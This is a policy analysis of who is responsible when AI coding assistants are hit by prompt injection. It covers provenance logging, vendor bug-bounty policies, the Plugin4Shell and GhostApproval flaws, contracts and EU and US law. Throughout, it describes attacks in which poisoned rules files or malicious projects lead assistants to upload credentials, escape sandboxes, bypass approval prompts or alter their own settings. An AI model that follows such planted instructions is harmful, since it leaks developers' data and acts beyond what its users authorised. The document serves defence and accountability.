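The tool can easily fill in the source column because it opened the file itself. Identifying the author is harder. Version control records who last changed each line, but programmers can enter any name they like, so the tool should also check the account on the site that hosts the project. To assign a trust level, the tool needs a policy. The simplest would be to trust only the developer and her colleagues, though XOXO shows that a colleague can be the attacker.

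With this record, the tool could act before any harm occurred. Untrusted text is in the context window during almost any coding task, so warning the user every time would be useless. But it is much less common for an untrusted file the user has never seen to load as instructions, so the tool could hold back just that file.

After an attack, the record would help settle who was responsible. Here the last column shows that the tool loaded line 23 without showing it to the developer, so it is hard to say that she accepted it. If the entry were "Yes", the tool maker would have a much better defence.

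The record would not prove that line 23 caused the upload. Investigators would also need a log of what the assistant did, and they might have to repeat the session without the line to see whether the upload still happened.

The record should stay reasonably small if it doesn't store all the text. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) describes a prototype that keeps the source type, trust level and a hash of each piece of text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so anyone who has the original can confirm that it matches. If a developer's assistant made 500 requests a day at 250 kilobytes each, storing them in full would take 125 megabytes, most of it repetition. If 2,000 new pieces of text entered the window that day, a record with a 300-byte row for each would take 0.6 megabytes.

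The tool should keep copies of the web pages it reads, because an attacker can change a page at any time and nobody can recover the original text from a hash. Version control will usually still have the old rules file.

The record also needs protection, because an assistant that has followed a planted instruction might be able to alter it if it stays on the developer's machine. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on such records, found no system with an established guarantee against tampering and no benchmark that tested the complete chain from source to action. Employers could reduce the danger by sending each row straight to a server the assistant can't change.

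### How far can disclosure help?

The main difficulty is the amount of text. Anthropic's example session covers two modest tasks and puts about 22,000 tokens into the main window. That would take more than an hour to read, at roughly three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Several current Claude models accept a million tokens, which would take about 50 hours. So a context viewer is useful for investigating a suspicious result but impractical as a routine check. Štorek and colleagues also think it unreasonable to make developers review the context of every request.

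Vendors may also want to keep their system prompts secret, since they put a lot of work into them. Li and colleagues propose that each vendor publish a "context manifest", modelled on the component lists that some software companies already provide. It would list which sources the tool reads, when it loads them and what label it gives them. It wouldn't have to include the wording of the system prompt, so vendors could keep most of their secrecy. That wording isn't very secret anyway, since Pye came across the system prompts of three agents just by recording their traffic.

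A manifest would also tell attackers where to plant text, but they can already find out. Li and colleagues built an automated tool that found 28 of the 30 sources they had identified by hand in Codex, and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI. The tool needed source code, so a closed product would be harder to map, but Štorek and colleagues learned a great deal from network traffic alone. Publishing a manifest would probably help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to map each product only once, while without a manifest every employer has to do it separately.

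Privacy is a more serious objection to detailed logs. Microsoft warns that VS Code's debug logs can contain source code and other sensitive data. Salesforce's tool can remove access tokens and email addresses from its logs, but that option is off by default. A complete log of the context window could be more valuable to an attacker than any other file on the developer's machine.

Employers could misuse the logs too. Hou and colleagues warn that employers could end up using even simple totals, such as how often each developer retries a request, to rank staff. They propose that developers opt in and be able to withdraw, that reports to managers cover only groups, that companies delete raw transcripts after a set time, and that nobody use the figures to rank individuals.

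Making logging opt-in conflicts with security, because an employer can't investigate an attack on a developer who hasn't opted in. A provenance record could ease this conflict by showing, for example, that a stranger's rules file loaded at 09:14, without revealing the developer's code or how many attempts she needed to fix a test. An employer could reasonably require that record from everyone and make fuller logs optional.

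Even full disclosure would do little against the attack in XOXO. A developer could read every line in the window and see only a variable with a slightly different name. A provenance record would show that a colleague had changed it. Testing the finished code for security flaws would be more useful.

Tool makers should therefore tell users only part of what is in the context window, and do so when it is more useful to them. When a project comes with a rules file, the tool could show the file once, reveal any hidden characters, and explain that the assistant will treat the contents as instructions. It could show the file again whenever somebody changes it. The rest could go into a viewer and a provenance record, both on by default.

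### What to ask the model provider

CoSAI's framework for dividing responsibility includes a list of the minimum evidence that buyers should get from vendors. CoSAI expects a model provider to supply:

- a model card, which describes the model's tests and limits
- documentation of the training data
- tests for bias
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to attack the model
- a list of software components

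An employer can put questions to a sales team, while a developer on her own usually has to search the documentation. The provider's list leaves at least three things to ask about:

1. How often does the model follow planted text in coding tasks? A useful answer gives results against attackers who adapt, for every model that might answer a request. Anthropic publishes much of this in its system cards.

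2. Which kinds of text is the model most likely to obey by mistake? A useful answer names specific weaknesses, such as the tendency of Claude Opus 5.5 to follow instructions in pasted text.

3. How long does the provider keep prompts, and could it retrieve one after an attack? The answer should give a number of days, any exceptions, and who can read the stored text. If the provider retains nothing, as with most of the models that Zed hosts, an employer should keep its own provenance record.

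### What to ask the tool maker

CoSAI expects companies that supply agent software to document how the agent behaves and how people can override it. It also asks them for a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside audit of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Companies that sell a finished product should provide every item that applies to any part of it.

The list is a good start, but it doesn't specifically cover what enters the context window. A tool maker could provide every document on it without telling the buyer that the product loads rules files from subfolders.

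Buyers should also phrase their questions so that "yes" is not enough. *AI Security Questions*, a blog post by someone whose team answers customers' security questionnaires, discusses the common question of whether a vendor separates instructions from data. The author recommends answering "yes", although he thinks customers really want to know whether the vendor understands how each input influences the model and arranges the inputs as safely as it can.

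The post's example is more informative than that answer. It moves a customer's saved preferences from the system prompt to a user message, where the author says the model will treat them as data. This gives the preferences less authority, but models are also trained to follow user messages, and Ye and colleagues found that labels don't reliably control how a model reads text. A buyer should ask which label, such as system or user, each kind of text gets, and what else protects the user if the model ignores the label.

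For a coding assistant, seven questions cover most of what a buyer needs to know:

4. What can enter the context window without a request from the user? The best answer would be a complete manifest of the kind Li and colleagues propose. Anthropic's walkthrough of Claude Code comes fairly close. It says what loads, when, and whether the user can see it, but it describes a typical session and doesn't claim to list everything.

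5. How does the tool mark text that came from a stranger? Anthropic documents the label that Claude Code gives rules files, but doesn't mention any different treatment for one that arrived with somebody else's project. A better answer would describe a separate label for the model and a warning for the user.

6. What can the assistant do on a new installation before it asks anyone? The tool maker should list the files, commands and network addresses within reach, and answer separately for automated jobs, where nobody sees a dialog. Cursor and OpenAI document sandboxes that are on by default, and Anthropic documents auto mode. CoSAI also recommends testing override controls every quarter for agents that work under supervision, so an employer can ask for the latest results.

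7. Which companies receive the code, and which models read it? The answer should include small models that do background jobs. It should also say whether requests pass through the tool maker's own servers, as they did with Junie and still do with Cursor, even for users who supply their own API key.

8. What does the tool log without any action by the user, and where does the log stay? CoSAI's list for agents includes each tool call and its inputs, messages between agents, human interventions and attempts to cross a limit. It omits the source of the text in the window, so buyers should ask for that too. Microsoft's documentation answers this question unusually well, since it says plainly that the user must turn logging on beforehand and what sensitive material the log may contain.

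9. Which reports of prompt injection does the tool maker accept as flaws, and how soon does it reply? Buyers may not like Cursor's policy on malicious projects, but because it is public, they know to arrange their own protection.

10. Who pays if an injected assistant leaks a customer's data? Only a contract term that names the party and any limit on the amount really answers this. Someone who uses a volunteer's free plugin should assume that she will bear the loss herself.

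## What vendors do when a flaw is reported

A buyer can compare a vendor's promises about prompt injection with what the vendor did when researchers reported a flaw. Usually a researcher first writes to the vendor privately, explaining the flaw and demonstrating it. The vendor's security staff try to reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is and, if they accept it, write a fix. They may also pay the researcher, publish a warning for users and request a CVE. Researchers normally wait to publish until the fix is out or an agreed period has passed.

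A bug bounty programme pays for reports, while a vulnerability disclosure programme accepts them without payment and usually gives researchers some protection from legal action. Each programme's rules list the products and kinds of flaw it covers. The vendor can close a report about anything else as "out of scope", without paying or fixing anything, even if the attack works.

A vendor's decision about whether to fix a reported flaw shows which duties it accepts in practice, because a fix takes far more of its engineers' time than a statement about shared responsibility. The initial decision can still be misleading. In 2025, GitHub responded to Pillar's report on poisoned rules files by saying that users must review Copilot's suggestions, but seven weeks later its website began showing warnings about hidden text.

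### The written policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handled reports up to August 2025. They found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

Model providers did much better than other vendors. About 48% of them addressed AI flaws, compared with 17% of the others, and only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel. The gap suggests that a researcher will have more trouble reporting a flaw to a company that builds on somebody else's model. It doesn't show that companies take more responsibility for models than for tools, because the study counts a company that sells both a model and a coding assistant as a model provider.

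The policies that mentioned particular AI flaws treated them very differently:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

In jailbreaking, the user persuades a model to break its safety rules. Google excluded it on the grounds that it affects only the user's own session. Prompt injection has a victim other than the attacker, which probably helps explain why more vendors accept reports of it.

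Vendors also accepted flaws more readily when their policies described the damage caused rather than the method of attack. An injection that makes an assistant upload a developer's credentials is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data, so a researcher may do better to start the report with the stolen credentials than with the injected instruction.

Only 14 policies mentioned prompt injection, so a few vendors' decisions can change the acceptance rate noticeably. If two of the ten vendors that accepted it had not, the rate would have fallen from 71% to 57%.

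The vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight wanted evidence of real harm, and seven considered the result normal behaviour for a model. Anthropic gave a similar answer in the 2026 dispute over MCP, when it declined to patch behaviour it called "expected", according to Tom's Hardware. Four vendors thought the risk was low, including GitHub, which accepted it as a trade-off between security and usability.

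Five vendors excluded flaws that researchers couldn't reproduce reliably. Unreliable reproduction is a poor reason to dismiss an injection. If a model follows a planted instruction 2% of the time, a vendor's tester who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it work. But if 10,000 developers clone a project containing it, about 200 of their assistants will follow it.

Two vendors said they couldn't patch such flaws. One of them, OpenAI, said model security issues cannot "be fixed directly". That fairly describes the model's tendency to follow planted text, but a company that also makes the tool can limit the consequences.

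A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI in August 2025, but Piao and colleagues note that Cursor had already patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code through its agent.

### A security company's complaint

In an April 2026 Security Boulevard article, an employee of a security company complained that vendors had "almost universally" told the company that the flaws it reported were not their problem. According to the article, vendors often describe attacks on AI systems as "social engineering" or misuse by the user. Security companies have a commercial interest in persuading customers that AI vendors leave security gaps, and the article doesn't name the vendors or give the number of reports.

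The complaint is still compatible with the study's finding that ten vendors explicitly accept prompt injection reports and four exclude them, because those ten are under 4% of the 264 vendors sampled. A researcher who reported prompt injections to 20 vendors chosen at random from the sample would expect about seven to have no reporting channel and perhaps one to explicitly accept such reports.

A vendor whose policy accepts reports of prompt injection can still reject most of them, for example because the researcher hasn't shown enough harm. The company's findings included attacks on AI browsers and on the memories that AI systems keep. Some may have needed a mistake by the user, which makes rejection more likely.

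For coding assistants, "almost universally" is probably too strong. Most of the flaws in Ari Marzouk's IDEsaster collection received CVEs, and many involved ordinary editor features, which gave vendors something specific to fix.

### One flaw, four vendors

Plugin4Shell is a better comparison because researchers reported the same flaw to four vendors in the same month. It is a supply-chain flaw rather than prompt injection, because the attack arrives through a component the user installs and doesn't require a model to read or follow instructions.

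Coding agents install plugins from online catalogues called marketplaces. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin by recording the fingerprint of the version its reviewers approved, so that later changes can't reach users unseen. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the installation would still appear correct.

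Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so malicious code could arrive without the user doing anything.

AIR Security found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its account with the vendors' own pages in late September:

| Agent | Result | Date | Vendor's public explanation |
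|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June | None in the release notes |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | AIR Security verified the fix on 12 August | A line in the release notes about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix | None | GitHub's hosting service blocks the trick |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed this on 4 August | Google is retiring the product |

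The difficulty of the fix can't explain the difference. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

GitHub's explanation, which Sakis takes from press reports, covers only plugins stored on GitHub, but Copilot officially supports plugins from other hosts too. According to Digital Matters, GitHub also tells Copilot users in its documentation that later changes of this kind can't affect a pinned installation. Since GitHub has promised this, it should check that Copilot works that way.

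Google had a more ordinary reason for not fixing the flaw in Gemini CLI. It was withdrawing the tool, and companies often stop repairing products they are withdrawing. But some business customers still had access to it, and they had to switch tools or accept the risk of a known flaw.

AIR Security sells protection for agent plugins and says its customers were not affected, so it benefits from making the flaw sound alarming, but its argument about who has to fix it is sound. The agent chooses which code to install, so even a careful marketplace can't fully guarantee what gets installed. Users could avoid plugins altogether, but then thousands of them would lose a useful feature so that each tool maker could avoid writing one line of code.

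Two of the four products had no fix three months after the report, although this flaw could be fixed completely with little effort. Technical difficulty may therefore be only part of the reason when a vendor leaves a prompt injection problem unfixed. Nobody had reported a real attack by mid-September, which may have made the repair seem less urgent, and four responses to one flaw are too few to rank the companies.

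### Which injections count as flaws

If Copilot describes a change and the user accepts it or runs the result, GitHub says "the outcome follows from your decision" and won't pay for a report that outside text influenced the suggestion. To qualify for payment, a researcher must show that Copilot applied or executed the change "without the confirmation that step normally requires."

GitHub therefore treats an injection that leads to an action as in scope if it bypasses the approval prompt, but not if the user approved the action. In its reply to TrustFall, Anthropic similarly treated accepting the trust dialog as consent to the project's configuration.

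This rule is practical because researchers know what to demonstrate and engineers can nearly always add a missing confirmation. But it relies on users judging actions carefully before approving them, and most testers in Anthropic's own study approved a clearly dangerous command.

The rule also works badly for agents that seldom ask for approval. If a user has turned off approval prompts, the assistant may no longer "normally" require confirmation for anything, so a successful injection would not bypass any confirmation. Read that way, the rule makes GitHub responsible for fewer injections as the agent becomes more autonomous. CoSAI's framework instead moves accountability towards the application's developer as autonomy grows. GitHub could fix this by also accepting reports of attacks that get past whatever replaced the prompt, such as a sandbox or an automatic check.

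Cursor's stated rule is stricter than GitHub's in one respect, because its bounty programme generally excludes attacks that require malicious material to be in the project already. Its recent decisions have been more generous than this rule. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes a flaw that let a project's configuration run commands outside Cursor's sandbox. Cursor patched the flaw, which has a CVE, in version 3.0.0.

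Cursor also fixed GhostApproval, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* as a way around the approval step. A malicious project can lead the assistant to act outside the project's folder. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Amazon, Cursor and Google all rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. Cursor seems to make an exception to its rule when an attack defeats a protection the product was supposed to provide.

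OpenAI handles reports of flaws in its models differently from reports of flaws in its tools. In 2025 it said that model security issues were "not well suited for bug bounty programs", and it directed reports of them to another channel that paid nothing. In 2026, however, it fixed a flaw that had made Codex treat an unsafe command as safe, and it paid a bounty for the report. The distinction is somewhat artificial for a developer whose credentials are stolen, because the attack may have needed failures in both the model and the tool. But it does at least give researchers a reason to look for flaws in the tools, which OpenAI can repair completely.

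Google doesn't always fix flaws that it accepts as valid. It told Pillar that two findings in Antigravity were valid, and called one of the reports "of exceptional quality". It then lowered the findings' severity because it considered them hard to exploit, and did not patch them. Pillar objects that the attacks only require a developer to trust a poisoned project. Developers often open unfamiliar projects, so Pillar has the stronger argument unless the attacks also depended on something much rarer.

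Microsoft publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws, and Piao and colleagues found that the company had revised its rules on AI more often than any other vendor. A written scale gives researchers something specific to cite when they challenge a low rating.

### Fixes that users don't hear about

None of the five companies has consistently issued CVEs for these flaws. Cursor's sandbox flaw has one, and three flaws in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a version-control program, have one each. Google told OX Security that it would not issue one for a known weakness in Gemini CLI. Plugin4Shell had no CVE on 18 September, the day after publication, and Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors.

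Vendors that pay for a bug report don't always disclose the flaw either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but didn't tell the public about the flaws.

An unannounced fix protects everyone who installs the new version, but gives other people no reason to hurry. The nine release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover matters such as dropped connections and scrolling, but don't mention the plugin check. An employer that kept its developers on an older version for stability could have read all nine and sensibly decided to wait. If the flaw had been given a CVE, the employer's security software could have identified the computers that needed the update.

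Vendors have a good reason to stay quiet at first, because a detailed advisory can show attackers how to target people who haven't updated. Claude Code and Codex also update themselves, so most of their users probably had the fix within days. But neither point explains why there was still no advisory after AIR Security published the details, when attackers could read about the flaw and some users still didn't know which version they needed.

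A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions and the one that contains the fix. That format suits a missing plugin check or a hole in a sandbox, but it doesn't work well for a model that follows 2% of planted instructions, because the next model may still follow 1%. For that kind of weakness, a published attack success rate would be more informative.

### When a report concerns two companies

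In a successful injection, Cursor might load a rules file without warning, and an Anthropic model might follow the instructions in it. Cursor could close the report as a model problem, and Anthropic could close it as an application problem. The researcher reporting the flaw may not know which model was involved, because some tools use additional models for background work.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on other companies' models either forward relevant reports or say which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. Forwarding seems clearly better for coding assistants, because the tool maker can find out which model answered and what text it received, and already has a business relationship with the provider. The tool maker could keep the part of the report about the tool loading the file and send the provider the part about the model obeying it, so that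 neither company could close the case by blaming the other.

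## What contracts and law already assign

Under CoSAI's voluntary framework, a tool maker can be accountable for an assistant's safeguards, but the framework doesn't entitle a developer whose cloud credentials are stolen to compensation. She needs a contract or a law for that. Vendors could let customers enforce the framework's division of responsibility by writing it into their terms. So far, their published terms mostly make the customer bear the loss.

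### What users accept when they sign up

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Claude Code on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Outside Europe, they make the user responsible for "all Actions", which include changes to software and interactions with other systems.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make individuals responsible for what they enter and the output they get. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for the actions OpenAI's agents take on their behalf and for overseeing them. That clause applies to "related agentic features", which probably include Codex, although the separate section on Codex covers only the licences of the code it writes.

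Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which govern individual use of Cursor, the user bears all the risks of the editor's suggestions. Anysphere added that wording in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). Another clause makes users who enable automatic code execution solely responsible for the results, and Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* applies the same clause to companies.

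Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses that use Claude must decide whether its outputs suit their purpose, including where a person should review them. They are also responsible for all activity under their account.

| Contract | Who answers for what the assistant does | The most the vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals outside Europe | The user, for all inputs and actions | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
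| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | The user, for content and agents' actions | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anysphere (Cursor), individuals | The user, for suggestions and automatic execution | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, businesses | The customer, for its use of outputs and its account | 12 months' fees |

On a $20-a-month plan, the liability cap is $120 with Anthropic or Cursor and $240 with OpenAI. If a thief used a developer's stolen credentials to run up an $8,000 cloud bill, the smaller cap would cover 1.5%. The developer might not recover even that, because Anthropic's consumer terms exclude direct as well as indirect damages wherever the law allows.

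The liability cap is higher for a company, but a company usually has much more to lose. With 100 developers at $40 a month each, Anthropic's cap would be $48,000, and the terms also exclude lost profits and lost data.

Some of the wording is open to argument when an outsider's text caused the harm. A lawyer could argue that an assistant was not acting on the developer's behalf when it sent credentials to a thief. Anysphere's clause on automatic execution applies to users who enable the feature, but Cursor now runs sandboxed commands automatically by default, so a user may never have enabled it.

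GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool takes a similar position.

### Which claims do vendors promise to cover?

An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims against somebody else. Anthropic and Anysphere indemnify their business customers, and OpenAI indemnifies customers of its API and business plans. All three cover intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the assistant copied protected code. In 2023, Microsoft made a comparable promise about copyright to businesses that pay for GitHub Copilot. None of these promises covers a customer's losses when a prompt injection makes an assistant leak data.

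Vendors could offer such cover, but it would be riskier for them than covering copyright claims. They can reduce those claims by filtering what their models write, but the cost of a leak depends on which credentials were on the developer's laptop.

Businesses also give Anthropic an indemnity, under which they must defend it against outside claims related to "Inputs or other data provided by Customer". Suppose a company's clients sue Anthropic after a planted rules file leads Claude Code to leak their data. If the file counts as the company's input, the company could have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own, except to the extent that Anthropic had broken the law or the contract. A lot of money could therefore depend on whether a rules file is user input, which CoSAI's matrix leaves open.

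Individuals outside Europe give Anthropic a broader indemnity, which covers both their use of the service and the service's actions. OpenAI asks only organisations for an indemnity.

Product documentation may give businesses a better claim. Anysphere warrants to business customers that Cursor will perform substantially as documented. If the documentation describes a sandbox that blocks unauthorised network access, and a flaw lets the assistant bypass it, the customer can argue that Anysphere broke a specific promise. A buyer should therefore prefer precise documentation to general assurances about security. OpenAI gave a similar warranty in its May 2025 business agreement. The terms tracker ConductAtlas reports that a newer version replaced that agreement in January 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms offer the service "as is".

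The same OpenAI agreement lifted the ban on indirect damages for a breach of OpenAI's own security measures, but kept the cap of 12 months' payments. Only gross negligence or wilful misconduct removed both limits. If OpenAI's own systems had worked as promised, an attack on Codex through a stranger's project might not have counted as a breach of those measures.

New features can come with less protection. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company pays at most $1,000 for harm from a beta service, or 12 months' fees if that is less, and owes no indemnity. An employer that tries an experimental agent on a machine that stores many credentials bears nearly all of the risk.

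Anysphere's terms also forbid customers to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" the service, unless the law gives them that right. An employer that bears the risk of injection would want to test for it, but should get written permission first.

### The licence of a free plugin

A volunteer's plugin usually comes with even shorter terms on who bears the risk. The MIT licence, one of the most common for free software, provides the program "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages. The Apache licence does much the same, except where the law doesn't allow it, for instance for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. It also lets anyone who passes on the software sell a warranty, but only on their own behalf.

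This is reasonable for a free plugin, because its author has no fees from which to pay claims and one lawsuit could cost more than the plugin ever earned. A user's contract with the model provider doesn't help much either, since it doesn't make the provider responsible for how another developer's plugin loads files or runs commands.

### The AI Act says most about models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems people build with them. Article 53 requires a model provider to give downstream developers documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though the Act gives providers two more years to comply for models already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover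 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the maximum size of inputs (such as the context window length), but it doesn't mention prompt injection or attack success rates. Even so, a model's tendency to follow planted instructions is plainly a limitation that a tool maker needs to understand. Cursor could reasonably argue that a provider must disclose this tendency if it knows its model is especially likely to follow instructions in pasted text. The Act gives downstream companies a right to complain to the Commission's AI Office, which is more than a voluntary framework offers.

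Article 53 doesn't require the provider to give this documentation to the developer who uses the finished tool. It also exempts many models with openly published weights from the documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

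These duties only partly cover prompt injection. Protecting infrastructure mainly means stopping people from stealing or tampering with the model. Testing against attacks could include injection, but its purpose is to find dangers large enough to affect the public or society as a whole. An injection that stole one developer's credentials would hardly qualify, though one that spread through thousands of companies might.

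The Act's most relevant security rule, Article 15, applies only to high-risk AI systems. It requires them to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model fail. Most coding assistants aren't high-risk, because the Act reserves that category for safety components of regulated products and for listed uses such as recruitment, policing and credit scoring. Writing software is not a listed use, even when the software will have a high-risk use.

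The high-risk list includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a product that an employer used to rank developers by their assistant logs might be high-risk even though the assistant is not.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Ordinary coding assistants would remain outside the rules on either timetable.

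### The Cyber Resilience Act reaches the tool maker

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, fits coding assistants better. It covers software and hardware that connect to other devices or networks, including an editor or command-line agent that a developer installs. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells the product under its own name. Those duties also cover a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to work.

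For Claude Code, that probably brings Anthropic's model servers into the assessment. The case is less clear for Cursor when it calls another company's model, since Anysphere didn't design it. But manufacturers must take care that other companies' components don't weaken their products, and a court could well treat the model as such a component.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Several of them match protections that tool makers already argue about:

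- Products must have secure default settings, which would make it harder to justify shipping a sandbox switched off.
- They must protect programs and configuration from changes the user hasn't authorised. Planted text that leads an assistant to rewrite its own settings is a clear example.
- They must limit the damage from a successful attack.
- They must record relevant internal activity, though the user can opt out. A provenance record would be one way to do this.

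Each duty depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the risks, so none of them requires every assistant to have a sandbox. The Act also forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this rule could ban every coding assistant, because every current model follows some planted instructions. Regulators will more likely ask whether the whole product keeps the remaining risk acceptable, which would give the tool maker a strong reason to add containment.

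Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. This reporting duty covers products sold before the Act's main rules begin.

The legal definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness or susceptibility that an attacker can exploit. A vendor may therefore have to report an attack that its bug bounty excludes, once there is reliable evidence that criminals have used it. A researcher's demonstration isn't enough, so Pillar's tests of hidden instructions would not trigger the duty on their own.

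From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, which would address the silence that followed Plugin4Shell. They can delay publication for good reason until users have had a chance to update. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't cover free software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a plugin and accepts donations to cover its costs is normally exempt. The company behind Cline probably isn't, even though Cline is open source, because the company sells a Teams plan for it.

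Open-source stewards fall between the two. They are organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited flaws, but they face no fines. The foundation that now governs MCP looks like a steward. A company that builds MCP's software kit into a paid product would be a manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties. EU law would therefore put more pressure over OX's complaint about the launcher on companies that sell products using the kit than on the foundation that maintains it.

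### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act rely mainly on regulators and fines, while the new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she needn't prove that anyone was careless. Courts may order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A vendor that broke the Cyber Resilience Act's rules could therefore find it harder to defend against a later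 claim.

Several provisions suit prompt injection well:

- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. A claimant might pursue both Cursor and the company whose model it called, and recover the full amount from either.
- A company can't reduce its liability because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. It can do so if the injured person was at fault.
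- A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update while the product is still under its control.
- A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and no contract can exclude the liability. The $100 caps would not apply.

A defence for defects that nobody could have discovered probably wouldn't help vendors, because people have known about prompt injection for years. The argument that nobody can fully fix it is separate and concerns how much safety people are entitled to expect.

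The limits on damage matter more. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. They can't claim for property used only for work, or for data used for work, even if they also use that data privately. Under the directive's recitals, data leaks are distinct from data loss, and purely financial loss or invasion of privacy doesn't create liability on its own.

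The most typical harm from an injected coding assistant therefore falls outside the directive. A hobbyist could claim compensation if the assistant deleted her family photographs, but not for a stolen password or the cloud bill that followed. She might have no claim for the photographs if she could restore them from a free backup.

The directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, and it doesn't treat information or bare source code as a product. These exclusions probably protect the maintainers who accepted a planted line into their rules file.

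Frequent updates will complicate the starting date. An assistant that went on sale in 2025 may be almost entirely different software by 2027. A major change can make it a new product under the law, but a small security fix probably won't, so lawyers may argue over which update counts as major.

Another proposed directive would have made it easier to sue AI companies for carelessness, including for losses that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

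### US law relies on general rules

In the United States, a developer can sue a company for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care caused her a loss. Courts sometimes judge whether care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947.

Suppose a warning about unfamiliar rules files would cost a tool maker $50,000 a year. Without it, ten users each lose $8,000 a year, or $80,000 in total. If the warning would prevent every loss, leaving it out looks careless. If it would prevent only half, it would save $40,000, less than it costs. Someone therefore has to show how well the warning works, which is hard because nobody has tested trust dialogs on developers in their own projects.

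Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially between parties to a contract, which makes it much harder to recover damages for a stolen credential. California law, which governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for most customers outside Europe, stops companies from using a contract to escape liability for wilful harm. In 2025 the state's supreme court applied that rule to clauses that limit damages as well as those that exclude them. But a poor default setting is usually careless rather than wilful, so caps on damages will often still apply.

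Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that someone else was more at fault.

Whether strict product liability covers software is less settled in the United States than in Europe. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed that treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product, but the case concerned a teenager's death, so it gives little help to a company that has lost credentials.

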